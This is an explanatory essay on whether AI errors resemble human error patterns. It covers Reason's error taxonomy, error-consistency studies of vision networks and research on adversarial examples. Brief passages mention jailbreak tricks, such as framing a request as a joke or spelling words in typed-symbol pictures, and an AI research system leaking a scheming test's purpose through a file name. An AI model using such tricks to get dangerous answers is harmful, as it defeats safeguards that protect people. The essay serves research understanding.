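# Whether AI Errors Follow Human Error Patterns or Show Alien Failure Modes

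## What would it mean for an AI to err like a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems misread pictures, invent references, lose track of long jobs and get facts wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether these mistakes resemble human ones, first mainly in image recognition and later in systems that write, reason and work for hours on their own. The question matters in practice because hospitals, banks and courts have arranged their work around what people know about human error. Much of that knowledge and practice carries over if an AI system errs as a person would, but less does if it makes alien errors, meaning mistakes that someone familiar with human mistakes would not foresee, or would not expect from a system able to do the rest of the task.

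### How people go wrong

The most widely used account of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who became interested in the subject in the early 1970s after he spooned cat food into a teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's books, retells the story. Reason was making tea when his cat howled for food. The slip looked bizarre, but he was in a familiar kitchen where making tea and feeding the cat were both habits, and the cat captured his attention just as he was about to spoon something into a container.

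Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. When the plan is sound but the action goes astray, Reason calls the error a slip if the fault lies in carrying out the action and a lapse if it lies in memory. When the action follows the plan but the plan is inadequate, the error is a mistake. Mistakes are harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods, partly because people often disagree about what the right plan would have been.

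In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason gives medical examples of different types of error. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's dose has made a rule-based mistake, the misuse of a ready-made solution. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake, the kind people make when they have no ready-made solution.

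Reason argues that these errors are not random. On British railways, a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal, which suggested that the problem was badly placed signals more than careless drivers. When attention, memory or knowledge runs short, people fall back on whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people.

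Investigators can use the vocabulary of human error for machines without assuming that machines have minds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses "cognitive errors", such as overlooking a critical input, as a category for sorting incidents and suggesting causes, but explicitly does not assume that they involve human-like thinking.

### Safeguards that fit the errors

Because human errors recur, people can prepare for them. Surgical teams count sponges, needles and instruments before the first incision and again before closing the wound. If the counts differ, staff search the patient and the room and may take an X-ray. *Exploring Risk, Antecedents and Human Costs*, a study of Australian court cases, describes this procedure. Hospitals also know roughly when to expect a faulty count. Hariharan and Lobo (2014), in *Authors’ Response*, list long operations, staff changes, emergencies,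 and work outside normal hours with few people on hand as predictors.

Surgical counts are useful but far from perfect. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* reports an analysis of 153,263 operations, in which the counts didn't match in about one of every 145. There was a mismatch in 17 of the 22 cases (77%) where an item was left inside the patient. Only 1.6% of mismatches involved a retained item, but a mismatch still raised the odds of one more than a hundredfold. *Sentinel Events in Ophthalmology* cites a much worse record, where staff had declared the count correct in 88% of the cases in which an item was left behind. Twenty-two cases are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Either way, the people who count are open to the same distractions as the people who operate.

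Bookkeepers guard against a different sort of error with double entry. They record every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. If a clerk forgets one side or swaps two digits on one side, the totals won't match, but they will still match if the clerk records the right amount in the wrong account.

Courts rely on losing litigants to bring errors to appeal. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that litigants know something about which decisions are wrong, and that using this knowledge takes fewer resources because the higher court hears only some of the cases. The argument requires losers to have some idea when a judgment is wrong, not just unwelcome. An error that nobody involved could recognise would not reach the higher court by this route.

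### Precedents of unintended harm

Past errors are also evidence about future ones. People estimate the risk from AI using precedents, which here means past cases of well-meant action causing harm. The classic account of how such cases arise is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. Merton named five sources: ignorance, error, an interest in the immediate result so strong that people disregard other consequences, values that require an action regardless of its consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Under error, he singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. He also warned that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily bad.

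Neonatal medicine offers a case that closely fits his account. In the 1940s doctors began to keep premature babies in closed incubators with extra oxygen, and more of the babies lived. Many of the survivors went blind from a disease now called retinopathy of prematurity, in which abnormal blood vessels can pull the retina loose. *Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Iijima, 2026) reports that the prevailing belief was that oxygen was always beneficial, and that doctors lacked reliable instruments for measuring how much a baby received. Some babies breathed air with more than 70% oxygen for weeks. Doctors identified the cause only in the 1950s. By then the disease was the leading cause of blindness in preschool children, according to *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* (Mathias, Chang and colleagues, 2021).

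A randomised trial exposed the harm. Doctors assigned babies under 1,500 grams either to routine oxygen, above 50% for 28 days, or to a reduced supply. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype* reports that mortality was about the same in both groups (22% and 21%), while blinding disease fell by half with less oxygen. Hospitals then restricted oxygen. According to a later estimate, this caused 16 deaths for every case of blindness prevented, though the trial had shown no sign of such an increase.

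An outsider can follow the reasoning at every step. Doctors applied a good rule (struggling babies need oxygen) beyond the range where it held, then restricted oxygen too widely. Arguments from precedent rely on errors being recognisable in this sense. Once the harm appears, other experts can suspect the treatment, work out why it seemed sensible and design a test. Recognition can still be slow. Here it took about a decade, and many children lost their sight in the meantime.

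Some AI safety researchers doubt that AI errors will be recognisable even in this weaker sense. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of "alien mistakes" in research that AI systems carry out. Their example is a system that writes a test for deceptive behaviour in another AI and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the other AI that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it, even though it is trivial to fix. The example does not show how common such errors are. If they are common, human precedents may be a poor guide to the risk and may lead people to underestimate it.

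### How AI systems learn, and why their errors might differ

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output. A network learns to do this from many examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by programmers. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers a little to bring the output closer to the desired one. A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. One common method of further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters prefer.

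An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the system learned from. For example, if a network learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in meadows, a picture of a cow on a beach may be very different from its training data, even though a child would recognise the cow easily. Inputs that are unusual for a network therefore need not be ones that people find hard. A standard image classifier will also return a label for any picture, however strange.

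There are also reasons to expect AI errors to resemble human ones. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and it is full of human mistakes and habits of thought. Human raters then further shape the models' answers.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the popular case that AI errors differ from human ones. They describe four patterns in human error that people rely on. Human errors tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge. They cluster, so one calculus mistake makes another likely. They come and go with fatigue and distraction, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. And people often admit their ignorance, so someone who is bad at calculus will usually say so.

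In their view, language models break these patterns. Their errors occur at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to say that cabbages eat goats. The model is equally confident when right and when wrong. Even after seeing a model explain what makes a product profitable, a business cannot be sure that the model "won't forget what money is".

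This is an essay with examples, written about the models of its day, and it describes human error more tidily than Reason does. Slips happen in the most practised tasks, not at the edge of knowledge, and Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. The bus driver in Wales also expressed no doubt. The four regularities describe knowledge-based mistakes well but slips rather badly, so failing at an easy task does not by itself make an AI's error alien. A human slip is intelligible because of its cause, usually a habit or a distraction. It is an open question whether AI failures on easy tasks have causes that people could learn to anticipate in the same way.

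Schneier and Sanders also concede several likenesses between models and people. Models tend to produce names that were common in their training data, such as "America", when a question is about somewhere more exotic, which is close to Reason's observation that the mind falls back on the frequent and familiar. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people. Others would not, such as spelling out words in pictures made of typed symbols, which one group used to get dangerous questions answered. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as they change the results of opinion polls.

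This last likeness weakens under testing. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In some pairs, the second version contained a change known to shift human answers, such as reversing the order of the options. In others, it contained only typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't shift people's answers. No model followed the human pattern across all five kinds of biasing change, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to the garbled spelling. Models trained with human feedback tended to react less to the changes that sway people and more to the typos. The models tested were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar mismatch.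 People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, while the models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

### Five respects in which errors can be alike

Errors can be "human-like" in at least five respects, which need to be distinguished because the safeguards described above do not all depend on the same ones.

In the most basic sense, an AI errs like a human if it fails on the same items that people fail on. Two decision makers who are each right 90% of the time will share some errors by chance, so researchers measure error consistency, the overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce. If an AI's errors are similar to people's in this sense, a supervisor can put extra checks on the cases that people find hard.

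A system may also fail on the same item as a person but give a different wrong answer. Someone who misremembers seven times eight may say 54, but few would say 12,000. In face recognition, according to *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), poor lighting and awkward angles typically cause human errors, while models are more prone to declare two different people the same person. The content of an error can make it easier or harder for a reviewer to spot. A wildly wrong number stands out on an invoice, but a reviewer who has never had reason to check file names may miss one that gives away a test. The content of an error also affects trust, since people react more negatively to mistakes that seem unnatural.

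Errors can also differ in whether they come with a warning. People hesitate, hedge, ask a colleague or look tired, and a good supervisor notices these signs. The nearest equivalent for a machine is calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Human warnings are unreliable too, and a slip usually comes without one.

AI and human errors may also differ in what triggers them. If a misspelling or an invisible change to a picture can turn a right answer into a wrong one, passing a test is weaker evidence of ability, because a system that succeeds on one version of a task may fail on another that any person would regard as the same.

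The last point of comparison is whether members of a group err independently. Second opinions and repeated counts help most when they do. Human experts err independently only in part, because they have often read the same textbooks, as their near-universal faith in oxygen showed. Copies of one AI model share everything they learned, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared training data and methods to make AI research more correlated than human research. Errors are correlated when several systems make them together more often than independent systems would. Such errors can get past a second check even when each one is the kind a human would make.

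A system may be human-like in one of these respects and not in another. A model could fail on exactly the questions that people fail on but show none of their hesitation, or choose the same tempting wrong answer as a person but drop it when someone adds a comma to the question. Even a single comparison can give mixed results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI model with groups of three people on items from areas such as deceptive AI behaviour and bias. Their scores were almost the same, 65.3% for the model and 62.5% for the groups, yet on roughly one item in eight the people were right and the model was wrong. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, while the errors of two models from different companies were more alike, with a correlation of 0.60.

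## Do vision systems misread the same images as people?

Researchers have compared human and machine errors most closely in object recognition, because they can ask people and networks to label the same pictures. Networks have for years matched or beaten people on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they recognise objects the way people do, because a person might miss photographs taken in poor light while an equally accurate network misses those with an unusual background.

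### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the measure of error consistency. It borrows Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to check how far two people agree when they rate the same material. For each image, the researchers record only whether each observer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. The expected agreement is the share that would result if their errors were independent. For two observers with accuracies p and q, that is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency is then:

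κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and a κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images.

Take two observers who are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of the images and both be wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. The value of κ then depends on how many of their 100 errors they share:

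| Errors in common | Images both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 810 | 82% | 0 |
| 60 | 860 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 100% | 1 |

Observers who share 60 errors agree on 92% of the images, but two observers this accurate would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated, so κ is only 0.56.

Two observers can have a κ of 1 and still work in different ways, just as two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. A κ of 1 is also possible only when the two are equally accurate. If a person misses 5 images out of 100 and a network misses 80, at least 75 of the network's errors have no human counterpart, whatever their cause.

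Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong labels the observers chose, so researchers compare those with a second measure, misclassification agreement. It measures how often two observers gave the same wrong label to the images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

Both measures are hard to interpret without a human baseline, because people don't all misread the same images. Agreement between two people is therefore the ceiling for agreement between a person and a network. If a picture is so distorted that people are guessing, their errors share no pattern for a network to match.

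### People and networks on the same pictures

To get enough errors to compare, Geirhos and colleagues used difficult pictures. Ten people saw silhouettes, line drawings and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the observer then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers gave the same pictures to 16 convolutional networks, the standard type of vision network at the time, which build up a label from small local patterns. They also tested CORnet-S, a network whose designers had modelled it on the visual system of primates. On the cue-conflict images, the average values of κ were:

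| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (a network from 2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 (a later standard network) | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks' errors were far more like one another's than like people's, even when the networks had very different designs. A 121-layer network and an 18-layer network scored 0.793 for error agreement on the line drawings, the highest value in the study. CORnet-S, whose design was inspired by biology, made errors no more like people's than the ordinary networks did.

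These figures probably overstate the difference, because people were much more accurate than the network. The researchers scored accuracy on cue-conflict images by shape alone, so "elephant" was wrong for the cat with an elephant's skin. By that rule, people were right on about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 on 18%. κ therefore could not have exceeded about 0.12, even if the network had failed on every image that people failed on. For the line drawings, where the scores were 87% and 14%, the maximum was about 0.05.

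These two experiments show most clearly that people go by shape, while the networks went largely by texture. A network trained on photographs repainted in the style of other pictures followed shape in 81% of its decisions, and its κ with people was 0.195. People and networks both got about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which avoids the problem of unequal scores. Geirhos and colleagues still found a substantial difference on these photographs, but they had data from only two people.

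A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. On 12 of the sets, the best models were more accurate than people, yet the gap in error consistency remained large, so poor recognition cannot explain it. The more robust models were no closer to people in error consistency than the others.

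On the other five sets, which included sketches and silhouettes, people were still more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. Part of this trend follows from how κ is calculated, since its maximum possible value rises as two accuracies converge. But on the sketches, a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images agreed more with people than with standard networks, which no model had done before.

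Training data seemed to matter more than network design. On line drawings, two networks with different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two networks with the same design had a κ of only 0.10 when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted photographs. This may be because networks find the same shortcuts in the same data, such as using a meadow to identify a cow. More data does not necessarily make a network's errors more like people's. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images, recognised altered pictures better than people did, but its errors were not much like theirs.

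### Putting difficulty on a human scale

The 2021 results averaged over mild and severe distortions, which can hide differences between them. Distortions of different kinds are also hard to compare, because the setting on a blur filter has no relation to the setting on a contrast filter. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed most of the same human data on a common scale of difficulty. For each of 65 distortion conditions, they measured how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images. They then divided the drop by the normal variation in accuracy on undistorted images. (They first converted accuracies to log-odds, which spreads out scores close to 100%.)

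A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on undistorted images. The second was moderately hard for people, and the third was very hard. In the fourth, people did no better than chance, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with machines. They call the second and third groups "near" and "far" out-of-distribution, but here the terms describe how hard the images are for people, not how far they are from a model's training data.

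They tested 31 models of three types: convolutional networks, vision transformers (a newer design that can relate distant parts of a picture directly) and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. On moderately hard images, these models and the convolutional networks were more human-like than the vision transformers. On very hard images, the vision transformers were about as human-like as the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks were less so. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and statistical tests support the order given here.) The vision transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on easy images but less human-like on moderately hard ones, which is another case where higher accuracy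 did not go with greater likeness to people.

The κ between two people was higher than the κ between a person and almost any model. Another person's errors therefore predict which distorted pictures someone will misread better than almost any of these networks' errors do.

The wrong answers themselves were more alike. On moderately hard images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion often makes a picture look like one particular other thing, and that some of these resemblances mislead both people and networks. This is the study's best evidence for human-like error. But misclassification agreement covers only pictures that both a person and a network misread. It does not show whether a network's label is understandable when only the network fails, which is the more worrying case for someone checking its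 work.

The types of model differed in training data as well as design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of design. The convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on the standard ImageNet photographs, and the vision-language models on far larger collections. The study also did not include the much larger general-purpose models that people now use to interpret images, so its result about a human ceiling covers only specialised recognition systems.

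### Which category gets mistaken for which

Confusions can also be lopsided. A network might label many cats as dogs but few dogs as cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for such confusions in people and networks under 12 kinds of distortion. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 categories, 71% were lopsided for people, with an average imbalance of 4.2 percentage points. For networks, 54% were lopsided, but the average imbalance was 14.1 points, and the errors were concentrated in a few categories.

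The category that was overused changed from one distortion to another, much more for networks than for people. A supervisor could in principle learn which labels a network overuses and double-check those, but knowing that it overuses "dog" on blurred pictures would be little help with grainy ones.

Caglar and colleagues also found that the models ranked most human-like on error consistency, including the vision-language model CLIP, still had lopsided confusions in far fewer pairs than people. Training on distorted pictures did not produce the human pattern either. Networks specialised in a single distortion or trained on a mixture of kinds of noise had only weak imbalances, but in far fewer pairs than people. Another group, trained from scratch on distorted pictures, kept the strong imbalances. A model can therefore become more like people in which pictures it misreads but not in what it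 mistakes them for.

The size of the imbalance is more reliable evidence than the number of lopsided pairs, which includes even tiny imbalances and so depends on how many errors there are to count. Each person averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the standard networks and those trained from scratch on distorted pictures averaged between 12.1 and 15.4. Nobody has comparable human data for tasks with more than 16 categories, so the contrast might look different when an observer has hundreds of labels to choose from.

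### Do better models err more like people?

Some studies have found that vision models become less human-like as they improve. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 networks use to recognize objects. Players of an online game had marked the most useful parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's output. People tended to pick out the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. The best-aligned network reached 38% of the agreement that people had with one another, while the most accurate one reached only 22%.

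Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found a similar trend in a different task. People had rated how visible various distortions were in a set of photographs. The researchers compared these ratings with how much each distortion changed a vision transformer's internal representation of the picture. Larger transformers matched the human ratings less well, and so did those trained more times on the same images. Training on ten times as many different images made little difference.

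Neither study measured which pictures the models misread, so both are only indirect evidence about errors. A network could rely on the background and still fail on much the same photographs as people, and one that matches ratings of blur or noise poorly need not produce odd labels. The studies do show that higher accuracy does not automatically bring human-like vision.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, found a trend in the other direction. They showed 50 people and more than 1,000 models fragmented outlines of everyday objects. People still recognised half the objects with only 35% of the fragments in place, while most of the models were barely above chance. Failing to recognise an object that people see at a glance is a good example of an alien error. But models trained on more images did better (the correlation was 0.81), and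 GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was nearly as accurate as people. The study measured accuracy rather than error consistency, partly because error consistency is noisy and can require hundreds of trials per condition, so it doesn't establish whether the errors that remain are the ones people make.

Developers can also train vision systems directly to be more like people. Fel and colleagues' method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes a network during training for relying on different parts of a picture from those that people marked. In one vision transformer, this raised agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level and increased accuracy by 4%. The effect carried over to another task, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy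 rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary version's, although it had not been trained to do this.

A second method uses judgments of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They adjusted existing vision models with a training set called AligNet, which carries over the structure of such human choices. In one version of the task, the adjusted models matched the majority's choice more often than people agreed with one another (89.21%). This is possible because individuals vary, and a model that has learned the average choice can be closer to the majority than a typical individual is. The human ceiling therefore applies when researchers compare a model with one person at a time, but not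 when they compare it with a group's combined answer.

These two methods show that much of the difference between human and machine vision comes from training, and that developers can reduce it without losing accuracy. The methods target the features a network uses and the similarities it represents, so researchers would need to test separately whether they also increase error consistency. Whether it is desirable for a network to share people's mistakes is another question.

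### Performance and competence

All these comparisons infer something about how a system works from how it behaves under test, a step cognitive scientists have long been wary of. They distinguish competence, the internal knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the behaviour of a system that exercises it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains this distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired has not necessarily forgotten the grammar.

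*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. When a network fails in an unhumanlike way, the cause may be a deep difference in what it can do or something superficial. For example, nearly all of the models failed to recognise the fragmented objects when Lonnqvist and colleagues used the models' ordinary labels. The models did much better when the researchers trained a simple new output stage on 120 fragmented pictures, though most still fell short of people. The networks therefore contained some of the information needed to recognise the objects, but their ordinary labels didn't use it.

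A fair comparison therefore has to remove differences unrelated to the ability being tested. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, stress that people and machines should do the same task. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues cropped the pictures to the size the networks receive, so that people saw no more than the networks did. They converted the networks' 1,000 possible labels into the 16 that people could choose from. They showed each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, because most of these networks process an image in a single pass, whereas a person who keeps looking can process it repeatedly. This is fair to the networks, but it means that the experiments record only the errors people make at a glance. A radiologist who can study a scan for minutes might make fewer mistakes and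 different ones.

What counts as a correct answer needs the same care. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Tests with cue-conflict images come close to this problem because they score the human preference for shape as correct. Ordinary test sets do too, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, and a network that correctly identifies one of those images is marked wrong.

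Firestone's objection fits both the unequal accuracies in the 2020 experiments and the way texture was scored. The gap on the 12 image sets from 2021 is harder to explain this way, since the models were at least as accurate as people and the researchers had matched the picture sizes and label choices. The objection matters more for theories of vision than for safety, because a hospital or car maker has to deal with the labels a system gives, even if the system has knowledge it doesn't use. Competence does matter to them when they judge how long a weakness will last. If the fault is superficial, a small change to the output stage or the training may remove it, and the system's past errors will then be a poor guide to its next version.

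## What do adversarial examples show about the difference?

Unlike most of the distorted pictures in these comparisons, adversarial examples are usually not hard for people. They are inputs constructed to make a system err, often by changes that a person would not notice or would ignore. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image-recognition network mislabel it. In the best-known example, published in 2014 by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, a network recognised a panda but labelled an altered copy of the picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change to each pixel was too small for an ordinary image file to record.

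Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled networks with other designs, and even drew the same wrong label from them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers had first expected each example to work only on the network it was made for, and that most of their other early intuitions also proved wrong. Some attacks also worked on physical objects, using changes that people can see but ignore. Stickers made a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses led face-recognition software to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

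### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by simple addition. Suppose a system scores a picture by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.5, and some are positive and others negative. Now change every input by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is:

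1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

If the score is the log-odds of "gibbon" against "panda", an increase from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the probability of "gibbon" from 8% to 92%, even though no single input has changed by more than 0.01.

The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If each input moved up or down at random, their effects would mostly cancel out. With every weight 0.5 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the shift when the changes all push the output the same way. A network can therefore cope with visible camera noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern. The effect also grows with the number of inputs, and even a small colour photograph has more than 100,000.

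Neural networks have non-linear parts, but as Buckner explains, they still seem to be too linear for inputs far from their training examples. Small differences can build up through many layers and produce a very confident wrong answer. Researchers at first blamed the non-linear parts.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that vulnerability to adversarial examples is foreign to human vision. They altered a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range at each pixel. Depending on the alteration, a standard network labelled it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. An attacker can do this with any photograph and any wrong label. In principle, a test set of such pictures could reduce a network's accuracy to zero and leave people's almost unchanged. These are clear cases of alien error,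 since nobody would expect a system that recognises bananas to mistake these for a crocodile.

### Do the same changes affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people are immune to adversarial examples. They made altered pictures that fooled ten networks at once, because such pictures are more likely to fool an observer the attacker has no access to. The changes were visible, at up to about a sixth of the brightness range. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

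In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the label favoured by the alteration more often than chance. In another condition, the right label was available, and the researchers compared the altered pictures with controls to which they had added the same pattern upside down. In 61 of 91 comparisons, a person was less accurate on the altered pictures than on the controls. The pattern therefore had some effect beyond making the picture worse. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design in which such patterns raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points.

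People with no time limit were generally not fooled, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial changes still influenced them slightly. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to push networks towards the label "cat", and the other towards a different label. With changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the copy altered towards the label in question 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the pictures chose that copy 85.3% of the time. When asked to name what a picture showed, people made few errors, even with changes eight times as large.

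Another group of studies asked whether people can guess a machine's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that networks label as familiar objects. They asked people to "think like a machine" and choose between the network's label and a random one. People chose the network's label 74% of the time. When another group chose among 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

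That last figure overstates how closely people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that a person could count as agreeing by matching the network on only 2 of the 48 pictures. Average agreement was about 10%, against 2% for guessing. In a new experiment, they replaced the random alternatives with plausible ones. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was now only 28.5%, against 25% for guessing, although the network was more than 99% confident in its labels. People could see roughly what kind of object a picture suggested, but they could rarely tell which one the network would name.

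The choice of test can also hide similarities between human and machine perception. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied garbled recordings that speech-recognition software understood but people had been unable to transcribe. Listeners could still tell the recordings from the same sounds played backwards, and could complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums hidden in the noise. A phone's owner might therefore notice a hidden command without being able to repeat it.

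Some of the remaining difference comes from the eye rather than from judgment. Elsayed and colleagues note that a network receives every part of a picture at the same resolution, while human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees, so a fine pattern near the edge of a picture may never reach the brain. They therefore added a blurring stage modelled on the eye to the networks before making their pictures. When they left that stage out, the altered cat looked less like a dog to people. If a network errs because of detail that people cannot see, its judgment may not be so different from theirs. But this doesn't explain the stop sign error, because people can see the stickers.

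### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos accept that these patterns can influence people slightly, but deny that this makes people vulnerable as networks are. Guessing which label a machine will give a picture is different from making the same mistake oneself. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered pictures, and the labels were always for similar things, such as a spider and a snake. A true adversarial example has to work on any picture that people normally recognise easily and produce any chosen wrong label. Ambiguous drawings and optical illusions don't qualify, because each depends on a particular image.

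They therefore propose the "crocodile conjecture", that no tiny change can make people see a picture of bananas as a crocodile. They would consider it disproved if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel changed by more than 1%. They think this is impossible because people rely on shape, which such small changes cannot alter much.

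The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, because researchers find adversarial examples by using a network's responses to guide the search, and they cannot search a brain that way. People may have weaknesses that do not carry over from networks, a possibility that Elsayed and colleagues leave open. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Nic Ford and others that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it handles many inputs and makes some errors under ordinary noise. Even if that is right, people and networks may have different ones.

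Somewhat larger changes can alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a network designed to resist them, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. This is a standard limit in robustness tests, based on the assumption that such changes never alter what a picture shows. Some of the successful attacks also changed people's answers, and observers overwhelmingly took one altered picture of a house for a road. The limit was about three times the one in the conjecture, and mistaking a house for a road is a much less drastic error than mistaking bananas for a crocodile. Still, people may share some of the apparent failures of robust networks.

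The best defence so far is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It makes networks harder to fool and, in some respects, more human-like. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people could recognise the pictures that most strongly activated a network trained to be robust. Those pictures alone would suggest that the training brings networks much closer to people.

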